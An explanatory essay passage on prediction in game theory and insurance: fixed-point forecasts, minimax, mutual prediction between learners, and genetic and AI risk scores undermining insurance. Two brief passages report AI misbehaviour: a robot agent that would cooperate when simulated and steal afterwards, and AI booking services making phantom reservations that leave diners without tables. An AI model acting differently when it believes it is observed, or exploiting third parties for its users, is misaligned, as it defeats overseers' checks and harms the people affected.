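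Continuity is plausible for a large electorate because different voters react at different thresholds, but it fails if everyone reacts at the same one. Suppose all the regulars at a bar go if the forecast is that 60% or fewer of them will attend, and stay home if it is higher. Attendance will then be 100% after any forecast up to 60% and zero after any higher one, so no published forecast can be right. The same problem arises with a single opponent who hears what he is predicted to do and does the opposite. The argument is of little use for predicting him unless he chooses at random or never learns of the forecast.

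Even with continuity, the theorem guarantees only that an accurate forecast exists. The forecaster still has to know how people will react to the forecast. There may also be several fixed points. If depositors who expect few withdrawals leave their money in the bank, and depositors who expect a run join it, then either a forecast of calm or a forecast of panic could come true. Whoever publishes the forecast would then be choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

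*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of building AI leaves it badly prepared for such reactions. Developers train systems on records of the past and test them on fixed tasks, as though the world would stay the same once the system is in use. At the extreme, this would produce an AI that could foresee everything except the responses to its own deployment. In the paper's example, rival AI booking services make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't dine while tables stand empty. The more heavily a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, which makes the pattern disappear sooner.

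This argument concerns a method of training and doesn't prove that AI can never anticipate reactions. Trivedi and colleagues themselves call for training and testing systems among others that adapt. In Simon's terms, the past contains little evidence about f until people know the forecaster exists. The forecaster could publish predictions and learn from the reactions, but each improved version gives people something new to react to, and their own AI systems may adapt just as quickly.

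## What happens when one player can predict another's choice?

Someone who knows that a predictor is studying him can choose his action by flipping a coin. Whether this protects him depends on whether the predictor knows only how likely he is to pick each action or knows which one he will pick this time.

### The odds and the draw

In matching pennies, suppose Ann wins a dollar from Bob when their coins match and loses one when they differ. If Bob shows heads 60% of the time and Ann knows it, she always shows heads, winning six rounds in ten and earning an average of 20 cents a round. If he shows heads with probability p, she can earn an average of |2p − 1| dollars a round, which is zero when p is one half. So if Bob tosses a fair coin to choose, knowing the odds doesn't help Ann, but if she can predict how each toss will land, she wins a dollar every round.

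The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Each such game has a value, v. Ann has a mixed strategy that earns her at least v on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that holds her to v or less. Let u(x, y) be Ann's average payoff when she mixes with probabilities x and he mixes with probabilities y. The minimax theorem is then

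max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

On the left, Bob picks his probabilities after seeing Ann's, and in the middle, Ann picks hers after seeing his. Since the two are equal, a player who mixes optimally could publish his probabilities without being worse off. The equality can fail when the players choose actions instead of probabilities. In matching pennies, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing wins, so the left side would be −1 and the middle would be 1.

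A predictor might also see the other player's random choice only some of the time. Young and Belmonte analyze a version of the game with unequal stakes, in which Bob pays Ann $1 if both show heads, $2 if both show tails and nothing if they differ. Without a predictor, he shows tails one time in three and loses 67 cents a round on average. Now suppose Ann sees his coin, at no cost, in a share s of the rounds. His average loss rises to 2/3 × (1 + s) dollars, which reaches $1 when s is one half. Beyond that point, he does best to show heads every time and lose $1 a round, so better prediction doesn't increase her winnings. As Ann sees more of his random choices, Bob gives up the riskiest actions first. If the game has a third action on which a match costs him $4, he stops using it once she sees more than a fifth of his choices.

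### People make poor coins

True randomness protects a player only until the opponent learns the result. Keeping the result secret is easy in matching pennies but harder for a navy that picks submarine patrols at random, because the navy must keep the submarines hidden after they sail.

People who try to choose randomly in their heads don't get this protection. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in when its opponent repeated or switched choices. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people, far more than luck would explain. His colleague Claude Shannon then built a simpler machine that also beat people, though it kept track of only eight situations, such as winning, switching choices and winning again.

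The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a later test in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013). He wrote a short program that predicted which of two keys a person would press next, based on their earlier presses. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, partly because people alternated too much. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked, but one student held it to 50%. In matching pennies at a dollar a round, an opponent who guesses right 70% of the time earns an average of 40 cents a round.

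Professional athletes are better at randomizing. Mark Walker and John Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), found that top tennis players won about equally often when serving to the left and to the right, as the theory requires, but switched sides too often to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), found no such pattern in the penalty kicks of professional soccer players. However, a few dozen kicks per player are too few to reveal a weak pattern, and a predictor that could also read a kicker's run-up would have more information than past kicks provide.

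A player can make his choice unpredictable by rolling dice, provided he follows the result. But a general may want to roll again if the dice pick the road he likes less. If he does, his preferences affect the choice again, and a predictor can use them to anticipate it.

### When it pays to be predictable

Matching pennies is pure conflict, so Bob never wants Ann to foresee his choice. He may want it when they could both gain from working together. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, give an example in which Bob asks for a loan of $100,000. He can use it to make a profit of $40,000, which the two would split, or he can steal the money. A robot will act for him. The payoffs, with the lender's first, are in thousands of dollars. (The lender is Alice in the original, but Ann will do.)

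| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Ann walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Ann trusts him, Bob earns more by defecting. She expects that and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Ann can pay 2 to simulate the robot, for instance by running a copy of its program, and so learn exactly what it will do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied this kind of prediction in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They assume that the robot can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't act differently when it is. Otherwise, it would cooperate in the simulation and steal afterwards.

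In equilibrium, Ann sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, and Bob occasionally defects. If he always cooperated, she could save the fee by trusting him blindly, and if she always trusted him blindly, he would defect. Their method gives the probabilities. Let d be the probability that Bob sends a robot that defects. Blind trust earns Ann 20(1 − d) − 100d. Simulating earns her 20(1 − d) − 2, because she pays the fee of 2 but walks out on the robots that would defect. These are equal when d is 2%. Bob gets 20 if his robot cooperates. If it defects, he gets 100 when Ann trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so he is indifferent when she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates 80%. On average she earns 17.6 and he earns 20.

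Ann and Bob are both much better off than if she walked out. If simulating reduced Ann's payoff by 1 instead of 2, Bob would defect 1% of the time and Ann would still simulate 80% of the time. A smaller reduction therefore makes Bob defect less often without making Ann simulate more often. This outcome isn't guaranteed, though, because the equilibrium in which Ann walks out still exists. If Bob's robots defect at least 90% of the time, simulating them isn't worth 2 to her.

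### Seeing only the odds

The result changes if the robot has a private source of randomness and simulation reveals only its probabilities. Bob could then replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Ann wouldn't walk out over a 1% risk. He can lower the probability further, to 100/120, or about 83%, because a robot that cooperates with probability x is worth trusting as long as 20x − 100(1 − x) is at least zero.

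If Ann trusted such a robot, Bob would earn about 33 on average and she would earn nothing. To recover the simulation fee of 2, she would need a robot that cooperates at least 85% of the time. But once she has simulated, she has paid the fee whether or not she trusts the robot, so Bob has no reason to leave her enough to cover it. Ann foresees this and doesn't simulate. Bob would then always defect, so she walks out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of prediction can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both players in any game that meets two conditions. The simulated player must see the other's move before acting, and he must always pick a response that no other response would improve on for both of them.

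It can help if Ann can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can do this by putting her money somewhere safer but more heavily taxed, where cooperation earns each of them 10 and defection transfers 25 from her to him. The robot can't tell full trust from partial trust. If Ann learns that it cooperates with probability x, she prefers full trust only if x is at least 75/85, or about 88%. Just below that level, she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average earnings fall from about 29 to about 12. So he doesn't lower x below about 88%, where she earns an average of 5.9, more than the fee.

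Ann still wants to avoid the fee, so she doesn't always simulate, and Bob can sometimes send a worse robot without being caught. With these payoffs, in one equilibrium Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Ann simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. The table shows the averages in the best equilibrium found for each case.

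| What Ann can learn for a fee of 2 | Can she trust partially? | Ann's average | Bob's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's exact action | No | 17.6 | 20 |
| The robot's probabilities | No | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's probabilities | Yes | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Weaker prediction can be better for cooperation. Suppose that after a successful deal Bob must keep his profits in an account with a password. If Ann can predict his exact choices, she can predict the password and take the money, so he refuses to deal with her. If she can predict only the probabilities of his choices, a randomly generated password keeps his profits safe. Kovařík and colleagues combine this with the partial-trust game to get a case in which predicting exact actions doesn't help both players but predicting probabilities does, because Ann can learn enough to trust Bob without learning his password.

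There is probably no simple rule for telling in which games such prediction helps. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the ability to learn a player's probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any existing one. The problem is therefore at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses a mix of games in which a good outcome was already possible without simulation and games in which it wasn't, and telling these apart is itself NP-hard. Small games, like the ones above, are still easy to solve. The 2023 paper also shows that prediction makes almost all games easier to solve if it reveals exact actions and takes few resources.

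### Holmes and Moriarty

In all these examples only one player predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern asked in 1928 what happens when both do, and took his example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes flees London by train, hoping to reach Dover and escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty follows. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Like the traveller choosing a bridge, Holmes has no plan that is safe if his pursuer expects it. Morgenstern thought that two perfect predictors would second-guess each other forever and never act.

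Von Neumann had published a way out in the same year. As Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* explains it, Holmes should assume that Moriarty will foresee his decision and limit the damage. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty these payoffs, with Holmes getting the opposite:

| | Holmes gets off at Canterbury | Holmes goes on to Dover |
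| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | 100 | −50 |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 0 | 100 |

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* counts it as a draw if Holmes survives by getting off at Canterbury, because he is still in England. In equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60%, and Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60%. They meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is why the book calls Holmes "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London.

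Moriarty gains nothing by working out that Holmes has a 60% chance of getting off at Canterbury. His average payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 if he goes to Canterbury and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if he goes to Dover. The regress stops because Holmes doesn't need to hide his odds. But if Moriarty could foresee where Holmes would actually get off, he would be certain to kill him.

This solution assumes that both men know the payoffs and work out the same equilibrium. If they don't, they would have to learn about each other by playing repeatedly. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them correctly and always play a best reply. They proved that if each player gives some positive probability, however small, to what the other will actually do, both learn to predict each other and play comes to resemble an equilibrium.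 They called this condition a "grain of truth", and later work showed that it can be very hard to meet.

### Why good predictors can defeat each other

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed how the condition can fail even when both players know the payoffs. In one of his examples, two players repeat matching pennies, and each thinks the other is doing one of three things: always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a coin. A player with these beliefs does better to watch the first round and exploit what he sees than to do any of the three himself, so each does something the other was certain he would not do.

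Suppose both show heads in the first round. Ann, who wants to match, guesses that Bob may always show heads, so she keeps showing heads. Bob, who wants to differ, makes the same guess about her and switches to tails for good. Ann has now seen him show heads and then tails, which fits only one of her three theories, that he is tossing a coin. Every choice does equally well against a coin, so she may as well stay with heads. If she does, she loses every round from then on while believing that Bob's choices are random.

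Letting the players consider more strategies doesn't solve the problem. For any strategy without randomness, there is another that beats it every round. If Ann considers enough strategies to include the one that beats hers, and could learn to predict it, then her own strategy can't be a best reply in every case. Nachbar proved this for "neutral" sets of strategies. Roughly, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, includes trivial variants of its members (such as swapping heads and tails) and doesn't require randomness. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and several other games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in such a set and also find a best reply within it. The same is true of many other games if the players care little enough about the future. Nachbar points out that learning may still succeed, but caution and good reasoning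 don't guarantee it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result.

Foster and Young (2001) present a stronger result, about players who don't know each other's payoffs, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. They replace the dollar in matching pennies with four prizes: an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. The players see each other's past choices and try to predict the odds of the next one, which is easier than predicting the choice itself.

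If Ann's prediction leads her to show heads for certain, a good predictor in Bob's place will expect heads and show tails for certain, so Ann should have predicted tails. No pair of definite choices is stable, so if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomizing. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only if both actions are worth exactly the same to her. If Bob expects heads with probability 12.7%, his tastes would have to make heads and tails worth exactly the same to him at that probability. If his tastes come from a continuous range, the chance of that is zero. He could have reached only finitely many predictions from the rounds so far, so the chance that his tastes fit any of them is still zero.

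This short version assumes that players care only about the next round. Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of patience and any method of learning from observed actions. They take a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every action, and they add small random changes to the payoffs, drawn once from a continuous distribution. Each player knows the distribution but sees only the changes to her own payoffs. Then, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, even approximately, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

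Neither result rules out a successful superhuman predictor. Foster and Young show that at least one player will fail to predict the other, but that may be only the weaker player. In Nachbar's example, Bob predicts Ann perfectly after the first round and wins every round from then on. An outside observer may also succeed where both players fail. Under some simple learning rules for matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads about half the time in the long run, and an observer can predict that average even though neither player is choosing at random.

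### How much the impossibility results rule out

Foster and Young's argument depends on perfect rationality, which requires a player to choose heads even if doing so gains only a millionth of a cent. Their *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) relaxes this requirement. If players accept replies that are almost the best, and keep testing their theories about each other against recent play, they can stay close to equilibrium most of the time and predict each other approximately. This seems to make the earlier result much less important in practice.

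Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to be ready for too many strategies. To reach equilibrium, they only need to learn to predict what a sensible opponent would do. In a game where both players want to coordinate, a strategy that beats yours every round also hurts whoever plays it, so you can safely ignore it. Players can therefore still learn to reach equilibrium in many coordination games, but the argument doesn't extend to matching pennies, where an opponent who beats you every round is playing very well.

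*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) offers a more ambitious reply. It constructs a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as best replies to reasonable beliefs about the set. The construction relies on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. If a program consults the oracle about its own next move and then does the opposite, no definite answer would be right, so the oracle answers at random and the program's move becomes random too.

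Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to their set because it contains random strategies with no suitable deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's doesn't apply because payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can adjust beliefs until two actions are worth exactly the same. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up close to tossing fair coins, so here too they learn the probabilities of each other's actions but not which action comes next. The construction is far from a practical method. All the players consult the same oracle, which gives them a kind of agreement in advance, and although a computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, there is no general way to tell how close the approximation is.

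AI programs might try to skip the learning and read each other's code. This can't work for every pair of programs. If one program copies the choice it predicts and the other does the opposite of what it predicts, no pair of choices is consistent with both programs. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, argues that for a similar reason two players can't both observe each other's full strategies before acting. But each can observe roughly what kind of strategy the other has, and Wärneryd shows that this is enough to support cooperation, a result that matters for conditional commitments.

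Programs that resemble each other may not need to inspect each other to predict each other's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealized AI agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy cooperates because it expects the other to choose as it does. Many decision theorists would call this a mistake, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Even if it isn't a mistake, this reasoning can't help both sides in a game like Holmes and Moriarty's, where whatever one gains the other loses.

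## Would better prediction of individual risk end insurance?

Better prediction of who will fall ill or lose a house probably wouldn't end insurance, but it could shrink what insurance covers and close some markets, because people will share a risk on equal terms only while they don't know which of them it will strike. The tumour or fire itself doesn't react to being predicted, as an opponent might. The harm depends on how accurate the forecast is, whether it comes before people sign a contract, and whether insurers and customers both have it.

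### A forecast that comes before the contract

Suppose two people each own 100, and one of them will lose 75. Each is equally likely to be the loser. Both dislike risk, so let their utility be the square root of their wealth. The one who keeps 100 then has a utility of 10, and the one left with 25 has a utility of 5.

If they do nothing, each has an average utility of 7.5, the same as having 56.25 for certain. If they agree beforehand to split the loss, each has 62.5 for certain.

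Now suppose a perfect public forecast reveals who will bear the loss before they sign anything. The other person then has no reason to share it, so they make no agreement. Before the forecast is made, each again has an even chance of 100 or 25, which is worth 56.25. The forecast leaves the loss the same size but prevents them from sharing it.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer concluded in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that a community of people who dislike risk would pay an outsider not to reveal such news before they had traded. In the example, each person would pay up to 6.25.

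An imperfect forecast does less damage. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. The person it names then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 75 = 60, and the other has an expected loss of 0.2 × 75 = 15. Each can still buy full cover for a fair premium, equal to their expected loss, which leaves the person named with 40 and the other with 85. But before the forecast, each had an even chance of ending up with either amount, and that gamble is worth only about 60.4. After the forecast, they can insure against the risk that remains, but it is too late to insure against being the person named. The risk that new information will put a person in a costlier risk class before the next contract is called reclassification risk.

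If the forecast is right with probability a, one person ends up with 100 − 75a and the other with 25 + 75a. Beforehand, the prospect is worth ¼ × (√(100 − 75a) + √(25 + 75a))² to each of them.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Left to the person it names | Left to the other person | Value to each beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 60% | 55 | 70 | 62.3 |
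| 70% | 47.5 | 77.5 | 61.6 |
| 80% | 40 | 85 | 60.4 |
| 90% | 32.5 | 92.5 | 58.7 |
| 100% | 25 | 100 | 56.25 |

Improvements in prediction do more harm as accuracy rises. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy leaves each person about 0.2 worse off, while going from 90% to 100% leaves them about 2.4 worse off. Insurance's survival through past improvements is therefore weak evidence that it would survive much larger ones.

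The forecast does no harm if the two people sign their agreement before it arrives. But many policies last only a year, while a medical prediction may concern the next thirty, so people often receive the prediction before they sign their next policy. Some people avoid being tested for this reason. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) cites a survey of families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the gene BRCA1. It found that 57% of the relatives interviewed had declined a free test for the mutation, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

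Schlee (2001) proved in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy has a "representative agent", meaning that people's combined demand is the same as if one person owned all the wealth. According to Hatchondo's summary of the paper, the same typically happens if the total loss is certain and only its distribution is unknown, or if some people don't mind risk. When the total is certain, this happens because a forecast moves each person's fair premium up or down without changing its average, and people who dislike risk dislike that gamble.

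A large insurer comes close to meeting the last two conditions. If its customers' risks are unrelated, its total claims are fairly predictable, and shareholders who own many companies care little about any one policy. Earthquakes and pandemics fit these conditions less well because the total loss is uncertain too. Schlee's result also assumes that people trade after the news arrives and can't use the news to reduce the loss.

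Insurers have a reason to buy forecasts even if their customers lose as a group. In the example, an insurer with no forecast charges everyone 37.5. A rival with the 80% forecast can offer the safer person cover for 30 and expect to pay out only 15. The first insurer is then left with the riskier person, who pays 37.5 but costs 60 on average, so it must buy the forecast too or go out of business. Hirshleifer made the general point that foreknowledge can be very profitable to one person but worth nothing to the community.

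Justin Sydnor, a professor of risk management, describes the extreme case in the Wisconsin School of Business' *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026). If insurers could use AI to know three to six months ahead which houses would burn or be hit by hail, a family's premium would equal its loss.

### When only the customers know

A different problem, adverse selection, arises if customers have a forecast that insurers lack. Customers who know they are at higher risk then buy more insurance. George Akerlof explained in a 1970 paper on used cars how adverse selection can destroy a market.

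Suppose five equally large groups of customers have a 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% chance of losing $100,000. Customers know which group they are in, but the insurer doesn't. Each customer would pay up to 10% more than her expected loss. The insurer starts by charging the average expected loss, $3,000. People in the two safest groups would pay at most $1,100 and $2,200, so they leave. The average for the rest is $4,000, so the insurer raises the premium to that amount, and the 3% group leaves because its limit is $3,300. The premium then rises to $4,500, and the 4% group leaves because its limit is $4,400. Only the riskiest fifth still has insurance, at $5,000. This process is called a death spiral.

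If customers would pay 25% more than their expected loss, the spiral would stop earlier. The 4% group would accept a premium of up to $5,000, so the two riskiest groups would keep their insurance at a premium of $4,500. Whether a market collapses depends on how much customers' risks differ and how much they value cover.

Insurers can also offer a choice of policies. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, in a competitive market, riskier people may buy full cover at a high rate while safer people buy partial cover at a low rate. Suppose there are many customers like the two people above. Half have an 80% chance of losing 75, half have a 20% chance, and only the customers know which they are. The riskier people buy full cover for 60. The safer people would like full cover for 15, but insurers can't offer it because the riskier people would buy it too. At the low rate, insurers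 can sell only about 5.5 of cover against the loss of 75, because the riskier people would switch to a policy that offered more.

| Who has the 80% forecast | What the riskier person's position is worth | What the safer person's position is worth | Value to each beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Insurers and customers | 40 | 85 | 60.4 |
| Customers only | 40 | 81.7 | 59.0 |

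In this example, hiding the forecast from insurers hurts the safer people and doesn't help the riskier ones. But it does help the riskiest group in the five-group example where the spiral stops early. That group pays $4,500 for cover that costs $5,000 to provide, at the expense of the 4% group.

### Genetic scores and critical illness insurance

Genetic tests can give customers this kind of advantage because many countries restrict insurers' use of the results. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) estimates how much adverse selection could follow. Its May 2026 revision uses DNA and health records from 446,570 participants in the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people. It includes only participants of European ancestry because good genetic scores aren't yet readily available for other groups.

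The scores, called polygenic indexes, add up the tiny effects of a million or more genetic variants. The insurance is critical illness cover, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease. Azevedo and colleagues modelled policies that people buy at 35 and keep until 65. They assumed that insurers know factors such as age, smoking, blood pressure and family history, and charge the same price to everyone whose risk, based on these factors, is within 25% of the average. Customers in this "standard" class also know their genetic scores.

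To measure selection, they used the "implicit tax", which the economist Nathaniel Hendren introduced in 2013. It measures how much more than her own fair price a customer would have to pay if she shared a policy with everyone at least as risky as she is. Let r be her risk and A the average risk of the people in that pool. Then

implicit tax = [A / (1 − A)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)] − 1.

For the 4% group in the death-spiral example, A is 4.5% and the implicit tax is about 13%. The formula uses odds because Hendren imagined a policy whose premium is due only if there is no loss. Azevedo and colleagues summarize each market by the lowest implicit tax up to the 80th percentile of risk. Unless someone in that range would pay at least this much extra, the market can't extend beyond the riskiest fifth. Hendren found values of 7–35% in working markets and 43–83% in markets that had unravelled, where insurers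 no longer offered cover.

A policy might pay $100,000 if a man develops prostate cancer by 65. The average risk in the standard class is 5.2%, so a fair single premium would be about $5,200, ignoring interest and expenses. Without genetic scores, the implicit tax is 6.3%. If every man knew his current score, the tax would be 59.8%, well inside Hendren's range for unravelled markets.

The current score accounts for 9.9% of the variation in men's underlying susceptibility to prostate cancer. Azevedo and colleagues expect future scores to account for between 18% and 57%. The lower figure is the share that studies can already attribute to measured genetic variants, and the higher is the estimate from comparing identical and fraternal twins. At 18%, a man at the 5th percentile of the standard class would have a 0.4% risk and a man at the 95th would have a 16.5% risk, yet both would pay the same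 price. At 57%, the first man's risk would be close to zero and the second's would be 31.4%.

The table gives the implicit taxes for all the policies, assuming that every customer knows her score.

| Policy | No genetic scores | Current scores | Future scores, low estimate | Future scores, high estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease | 6.3% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6.3% | 26.5% | 61.5% | 410.1% |
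| Breast cancer | 7.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 5.8% | 37.0% | 71.4% | over 1,000% |
| Schizophrenia | 5.8% | 42.1% | 178.3% | over 1,000% |
| Prostate cancer | 6.3% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 426.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.0% | 117.9% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Combined policy, men | 8.9% | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |
| Combined policy, women | 9.0% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |

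The estimates for combined policies matter most, because real policies typically cover 20 to 50 conditions. With current scores, these estimates are in the range of working markets, but with future scores, even the low estimates are in the range of markets that have unravelled. The very large figures for Alzheimer's and schizophrenia are less informative, because few people develop either between 35 and 65. Most customers' own fair price is therefore tiny, and any shared price is many times higher.

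If only half of customers knew their scores, the implicit taxes on single-disease policies would still be dangerously high with future scores. The implicit tax on a combined policy would be just below the range seen in unravelled markets on the low estimate and inside it on the high one. If only 10% knew, there would be little adverse selection however accurate the scores became, so wide use of the tests matters as much as their accuracy.

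Implicit taxes measure only risk, not how much people fear a loss. To account for both, Azevedo and colleagues built a market model from a US survey that covered people's health and their willingness to take risks. In the model, 30% of people buy a policy for heart conditions when nobody has a genetic score. That falls to 21.4% with current scores and to zero with future scores, on either estimate.

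That last result depends partly on the model's high fixed costs. Azevedo and colleagues had to assume costs of 26 cents per dollar of cover for only 30% of people to buy insurance when there was almost no selection. Customers in the model therefore gain little from insurance to begin with, and a modest price rise is enough to stop them buying it. Real customers who value cover more would keep buying after larger price rises.

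### Why these markets are still growing

Critical illness insurance shows no sign of collapse so far. Azevedo and colleagues report that it covers as many as 100 million people worldwide. They also cite market researchers who valued it at over $100 billion in 2021 and expected that to grow to over $350 billion by 2031. In a recent survey, every US company surveyed reported claims at or below what it had expected.

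This doesn't contradict their forecast, because few customers know their scores yet. Tens of millions of people have bought home DNA tests, but mainly to explore their ancestry. The number who know their scores could rise quickly, because the leading testing companies now include disease scores, often for less than $150, and health services such as Britain's NHS have begun trials that would tell millions of patients their scores. Conley (2019) points out that customers can also download their raw DNA data and have another website calculate the scores, so they can learn them even when insurers can't see the test results.

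Some evidence suggests that people would act on what they learned. In studies that Azevedo and colleagues cite, carriers of the variant that causes Huntington's disease were five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance. Carriers of APOE4, a variant that doubles or triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease, were up to 5.76 times as likely to buy such insurance or plan to.

The Huntington's variant does little harm to insurers because fewer than one person in 10,000 carries it. APOE4 is much more common, but part of the evidence about it concerns people's plans to buy insurance rather than their actual purchases. Both variants are linked to conditions that can require years of expensive care, which long-term care insurance covers. A genetic score that raises someone's estimated risk of colorectal cancer from 2% to 3% might not prompt them to seek insurance at all. Azevedo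 and colleagues assume that customers combine their genetic and ordinary risks correctly, but nobody has yet observed a whole market in which people do this.

### What AI adds to ordinary underwriting

Insurers underwrite applicants by estimating each person's risk from medical records, questionnaires, family history and sometimes blood tests. AI models that predict disease from health records could make these estimates more accurate. Unlike secret genetic scores, these predictions could be available to both insurers and applicants, so they might reduce adverse selection while increasing reclassification risk.

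The best-documented model is Delphi-2M, presented in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025). The researchers trained it on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it on those of 1.9 million Danes. It processes a medical history much as a language model processes text, and predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will be diagnosed with next, and when.

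A standard measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who gets the disease than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 in comparisons between people of the same sex and similar age, falling to 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead.

In the two-person example, a model with an AUC of 0.70, used only to pick the likelier loser, would be right 70% of the time. Sharing its forecast would lower the value of the prospect only from 62.5 to 61.6, so forecasts of this quality leave most of the benefit of insurance intact.

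Much of the model's skill also overlaps with what insurers already know. When Shmatko and colleagues had it simulate people's health from age 60, it got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and just under 14% after twenty years. Predictions from age and sex alone got 12–13% right. The model predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as existing clinical scores, and it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a routine blood test.

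ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) describes ALADYNOULLI, a newer model that adds genetic scores to health records and covers 348 diseases. It beat traditional clinical scores at predicting disease both one year and ten years ahead. For breast cancer within a year, its AUC was 0.782, against 0.549 for the Gail model, a widely used clinical score. One-year results can make a model look better than it is, though, because its records may include the first visits and tests that lead to a diagnosis. They are weak evidence of how well the model would predict the risk of a healthy 35-year-old who wants cover until 65.

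Long-range prediction without genes has improved slowly. Azevedo and colleagues note that the standard risk scores for heart disease in 1998, 2013 and 2023 perform about equally well, with only modest gains for some groups. Many blood markers reveal a disease only once it has begun, while genes are fixed at conception. The benefit of adding genes varies by disease. Current genetic scores raise the share of variation that a model explains from 36.8% to 37.8% for coronary artery disease, but from 6.0% to 12.1% for breast cancer.

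### When a warning can prevent the loss

A forecast can benefit people more than the loss of insurance it causes harms them, if they can act on it. In *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) call the gain from better decisions the Blackwell effect and weigh it against the loss of insurance, known as the Hirshleifer effect.

In the two-person example, suppose the perfect forecast lets the person it identifies start treatment early. If this cuts the total cost of the treatment and the remaining loss by at least 12%, from 75 to about 66, both people are better off, before they know who it will identify, with the forecast and no insurance than with insurance and no forecast. If the total cost falls to 40, the forecast without insurance is worth 78.7 to each of them at that point. If they had also agreed to share the cost before the forecast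 came, each would have 80, provided the person at risk still took the treatment when half of the savings went to the other.

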